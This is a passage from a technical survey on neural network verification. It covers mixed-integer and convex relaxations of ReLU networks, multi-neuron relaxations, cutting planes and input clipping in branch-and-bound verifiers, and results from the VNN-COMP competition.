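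LayerABS shows larger improvements over other verifiers, but most of them don't come from the new SART encoding. LayerABS first tries DeepPoly alone, then an exact encoding of only the last two layers, and encodes the whole network only if both fail. On the MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, MIPVerify timed out on 34 images, while LayerABS timed out on 17 with either SART or the standard encoding. Across six MNIST networks, switching LayerABS from the standard encoding to SART solved at most two more images per network and reduced the mean time by 2.8% to 8.6%.

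LayerABS also solved many more images than β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that can run on graphics processors. In these tests, β-CROWN found no counterexamples on any of the six networks, while LayerABS found 12 on the smallest one alone. A verifier that first ran a gradient attack might well have found some of them, so β-CROWN's setup may partly explain the gap. Xu and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the tests with different settings.

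## What a single-neuron hull misses

A network's formulation can fail to be ideal even if every neuron in it has an ideal formulation. Two neurons that share one input are enough to show this. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$p = \max\{0,\, x\}, \qquad q = \max\{0,\, -x\}.$$

The expression $p - q - x$ is 0 for every $x$. If $x$ is positive, then $p = x$ and $q = 0$. If $x$ is negative, then $p = 0$ and $q = -x$.

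Each neuron has a single input, so its big-M formulation is ideal:

$$p \ge 0, \quad p \ge x, \quad p \le x + 1 - z_p, \quad p \le z_p,$$

$$q \ge 0, \quad q \ge -x, \quad q \le -x + 1 - z_q, \quad q \le z_q.$$

At $x = 0$, the relaxation of the first neuron allows $p = 0.5$ with $z_p = 0.5$, and the relaxation of the second allows $q = 0$ with $z_q = 0$. Together they allow $p - q - x = 0.5$. This point is a corner of the joint relaxation, and its $z_p$ is fractional, so the joint formulation is not ideal. Because the relaxation allows a value of 0.5, a verifier must branch to prove $p - q - x \le 0.1$.

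The error arises because the two single-neuron hulls can average over different inputs. Every point of a hull is an average of points on the graph. The value $p = 0.5$ is the average of the first neuron's outputs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, whereas $q = 0$ is the second neuron's output at $x = 0$. Averaging the second neuron's outputs at −1 and 1 as well would give $q = 0.5$ and remove the error. The hull of both neurons together enforces this because each of its points uses the same inputs and averaging weights for both neurons.

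Even with the extra constraint $z_p + z_q = 1$, which links the phases, the relaxation allows $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, with both phase variables at 0.5. The equation $p - q = x$ removes the error, but it involves both neurons, so no single-neuron formulation contains it.

In deeper layers, a single-neuron hull also misses the correlations among the neuron's inputs. The toy network's neuron $\max\{0,\, a + b - 5\}$ looked unstable earlier because the box for $a$ and $b$ leaves out the constraint $a + b \le 4$.

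### Relaxing several neurons together

The first joint relaxation was k-ReLU, which the verifier kPoly uses. As Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, describe it, k-ReLU takes up to $k$ unstable neurons of a layer and constrains all their pre-activation values and outputs together. The computation has three steps:

1. Bound the sums and differences of the group's pre-activation values, which gives a polytope.
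2. Cut the polytope into at most $2^k$ pieces, one for each combination of phases. The outputs are linear on each piece.
3. Take the convex hull of all the pieces with their outputs attached.

The gain depends on whether the first step relates the pre-activation values to each other. If that step gives only a separate range for each value, the polytope is a box, and the hull is just the product of the separate triangles. For $p$ and $q$, the pre-activation values are $x$ and $-x$, and the first step shows that they sum to 0. Every piece then satisfies $p - q = x$, so the hull does too.

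The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the group. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Each triple has up to eight pieces and needs 26 bounds on its sums and differences. A verifier therefore has to keep the groups small and relax only some of them. PRIMA, a 2022 successor to kPoly, also approximates the hulls instead of computing them exactly.

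Joint relaxations of this kind do not replace the hull over a neuron's inputs. Mao and colleagues consider the network $x_2 + \max\{0,\, x_1 - x_2\}$, which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. Only one neuron is unstable, so k-ReLU has no other unstable neuron to group it with and reduces to the triangle relaxation, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. The hull over both inputs contains the inequality $y \le 1 - x_2$ for the unstable neuron's output $y$, so the network's output $x_2 + y$ is at most 1, which is the exact maximum.

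| Expression | True maximum | Triangle | Hull over each neuron's inputs | k-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p - q - x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2 + \max\{0,\, x_1 - x_2\}$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

So neither relaxation is always the tighter one, which fits the mixed results when Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared OptC2V with kPoly.

### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces computation by jointly relaxing only two or three neurons. The method first bounds every neuron with DeepPoly. It then scores the unstable neurons with an adapted branching heuristic, on the reasoning that a neuron worth splitting has too loose a relaxation. Finally, it selects the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

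Each joint inequality bounds a weighted sum of how far each neuron's output lies from a linear bound. The coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, and at least two are nonzero, which gives 4 choices of coefficients for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each choice, the method computes a valid constant for every combination of phases and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all of them. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

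In a worked example, DeepPoly shows only that the output is at least −0.15. Eight inequalities on two neurons raise this bound to 0.1, which proves that the output is never negative.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. They compared it with Marabou's usual DeepPoly bounds and with a version that relaxes nearly all unstable neurons in groups. The table gives the number of queries solved.

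| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of the 99 additional queries come from a single network. On the network with bilinear and softmax activations, relaxing nearly all neurons solved every query, so relaxing only a few is not always enough. Shmuel and Katz also report a mean time 17% lower than DeepPoly's, but the two means cover different sets of queries because each includes only those its method solved.

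Shmuel and Katz used their own version that relaxes nearly all neurons as a stand-in for earlier multi-neuron methods, so their experiment doesn't compare the partial method directly with kPoly or PRIMA. They also ran the joint relaxation only before branching, because they found it too slow to repeat at every subproblem. After the first split, Marabou goes back to DeepPoly.

### What convex relaxations can express

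Whether a relaxation is exact depends on how a network computes its function. The expression $p - q - x$ always equals 0, so a network with no ReLUs could compute the same function without any relaxation error. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) therefore studies which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation can handle exactly. For functions of one input, such a network exists for every convex piecewise-linear function under the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, and for every continuous piecewise-linear function under multi-neuron relaxations, using a single layer.

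The triangle relaxation is much more limited with two inputs. Mao and colleagues cite the result that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact bounds under any single-neuron relaxation, meaning one that constrains a neuron's output only through that neuron's pre-activation value. The result does not apply to the hull over all inputs, which was exact for the maximum in the table above.

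Mao and colleagues prove that a relaxation linking one neuron's output to all the pre-activation values in its layer is exact for the same network. They classify it as a multi-neuron relaxation, but its upper bounds on this neuron match those of the single-neuron hull over the inputs. They extend the result to any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two values at a time.

Their main result is negative. Even if a verifier computes the joint hull of an entire layer, the bound can be wrong by any amount. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons

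$$u_1 = \max\{0,\, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5\}, \qquad u_2 = \max\{0,\, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5\},$$

and the output $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which four more ReLUs compute.

The input $(-1, -1)$ gives $u = (2, 0)$, and $(-1, 1)$ gives $u = (0, 2)$. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must also allow their midpoint, $u = (1, 1)$, where the output is 0. No input produces this point, because $u_1 + u_2$ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1, but the relaxation gives 0. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

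Replacing the box around $u_1$ and $u_2$ with a tighter polytope doesn't help, because every convex set that contains all the values $u$ can actually take also contains $(1, 1)$.

Mao and colleagues count a neuron's affine function and its ReLU as two layers, so their theorem about single layers covers joint hulls over pre-activation values but does not directly cover hulls over a neuron's inputs, which span both layers. They also prove that errors can be arbitrarily large even if the relaxation takes the exact hull of every block of consecutive layers, where each block covers any fixed fraction of the network below 100%. The proof inserts layers that copy their inputs until no block is long enough to connect the two parts of a network like the one above. The hull of a block that contains an affine function and its ReLU is at least as tight as the hull over each neuron's inputs, so ideal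 formulations of single neurons can also have arbitrarily large errors.

However, every ReLU network has an equivalent version whose bounds are exact under the joint hull of each layer. The proof adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building this version requires already knowing that range. Mao and colleagues suggest that the result is more useful for training, which could favour networks that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds well.

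They also prove that branch and bound never needs more subproblems with joint hulls of layers than with single-neuron relaxations, and can need exponentially fewer. In this comparison, bounds must be exact and the single-neuron method can close a subproblem only once every neuron is stable. A verifier that needs only the sign of the maximum can often stop earlier, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

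### Cuts across neurons on graphics processors

Instead of relaxing groups of neurons in advance, a verifier can add inequalities that span neurons during the search. Bound propagation has no linear program to add them to. GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of the β-CROWN verifier, adds each cut to the objective with a nonnegative multiplier instead. For example, maximising $p - q - x$ with the cut $p - q \le x$ and a multiplier $\mu$ between 0 and 1 changes the objective to

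$$p - q - x + \mu\,(x - p + q) = (1 - \mu)(p - q - x).$$

The best bound falls from 0.5 to $0.5(1 - \mu)$, which is 0 when $\mu = 1$. As with the dual solvers described earlier, the bound is valid for any nonnegative multiplier, so a graphics processor can improve many multipliers at once with gradient steps.

GCP-CROWN passes the network's mixed-integer program to a MIP solver and uses the general-purpose cuts that the solver generates. These cuts can combine inputs, outputs and phase variables from different neurons, but the method depends on a solver that may perform poorly on large networks.

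BICCOS, its successor from 2024, infers cuts from the search itself. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample exists when neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. Every remaining counterexample must then satisfy

$$z_1 + z_2 + (1 - z_3) \le 2.$$

If the proof works without fixing neuron 3, the stronger cut $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ holds and excludes a quarter of all phase combinations instead of an eighth. The cut is useful in other parts of the search tree, where the verifier may have fixed neuron 1 as active but not yet split on neuron 2. It can exclude real inputs of the network, but none of them is a counterexample.

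Zhou and colleagues compare these methods with their own Clip-and-Verify. The table gives the percentage of properties proved. The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, MIP cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
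| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped most on oval22, which has only 30 instances, so the increase from 66.7% to 83.3% is five more proofs. On the two larger ResNet benchmarks, BICCOS added only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and clipping then added more than the cuts had.

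### Shrinking the input region

Clipping reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the three-neuron network from the section on searching for the worst case, the first backward pass showed that the difference in scores is at most $\tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2 - 0.1$. This bound was not enough for a proof, but it must be positive at any counterexample, which means $x_1 - x_2 > 0.4$. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the search can discard everything outside the smaller box $0.4 \le x_1 \le 1$, $0 \le x_2 \le 0.6$.

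On this box, the pre-activation value of neuron $a$ lies between −1.1 and 0.1 instead of −1.5 and 0.5. The new triangle gives $a \le (x_1 + x_2 - 0.4)/12$, so the difference in scores is at most −0.05. This bound completes the proof without a hull inequality or a split.

This step, which Zhou and colleagues call *relaxed clipping*, uses a closed formula for each input and each constraint. The constraints can also come from splits. If a split makes a neuron active, any linear upper bound on its pre-activation value must be nonnegative, which gives another inequality on the inputs.

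*Complete clipping* keeps the inequality itself, not just the smaller box. For a neuron $\max\{0,\, x_2 - x_1\}$, the smaller box still allows a pre-activation value of 0.2. The inequality $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.4$ limits the value to at most −0.4, so the neuron is inactive. This recovers some of the correlations among inputs that a box loses.

With one constraint, complete clipping is a fractional knapsack problem, which sorting solves exactly. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations.

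On a benchmark about the stability of a neural controller, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, with networks for database and video-streaming systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, so relaxed clipping was the better choice. The clearest gain was on a large quadrotor control problem, which the verifier solved in about 29 hours with complete clipping. It reached its three-day limit both without clipping and with relaxed clipping.

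### Where MIP-based tools stand

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share. The table shows six of the tools.

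| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Use of MIP or LP solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | MIP for smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | MIP as one of several methods |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | None mentioned |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | LP |
| Bright | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 | MIP for some subproblems |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | None |

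No tool in the competition relies on a MIP solver alone. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. When α,β-CROWN uses a MIP solver, it uses the big-M formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, with tighter neuron bounds from its own bound propagation. The ideal formulation does not appear in any of the tools' descriptions.

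SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then a single round of optimised bound propagation, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

The ranking has some limits as evidence. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, alone or with others. Rare errors also affect the scores, since a wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers earn. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers do not yet require tools to supply checkable proofs, but name this as a long-term goal.

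The results also show what sizes of network current tools can verify:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
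| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days. The largest image generators have many more parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks, but every generator has only five inputs, which the search can split directly. The object recognition networks have thousands of inputs, but their benchmark allows only tiny camera movements.

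The competition also includes harder benchmarks. One encodes 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much like the hardness proofs in the first section. Vibecheck solved all 100 instances. Another uses networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable without changing the function the network computes. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances.

Image classifiers remain hard to verify even after training designed to make them easy to verify. In a test of six such networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On the worst network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, it failed on 14%. The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many of the hardest, and the best tool solved 38.
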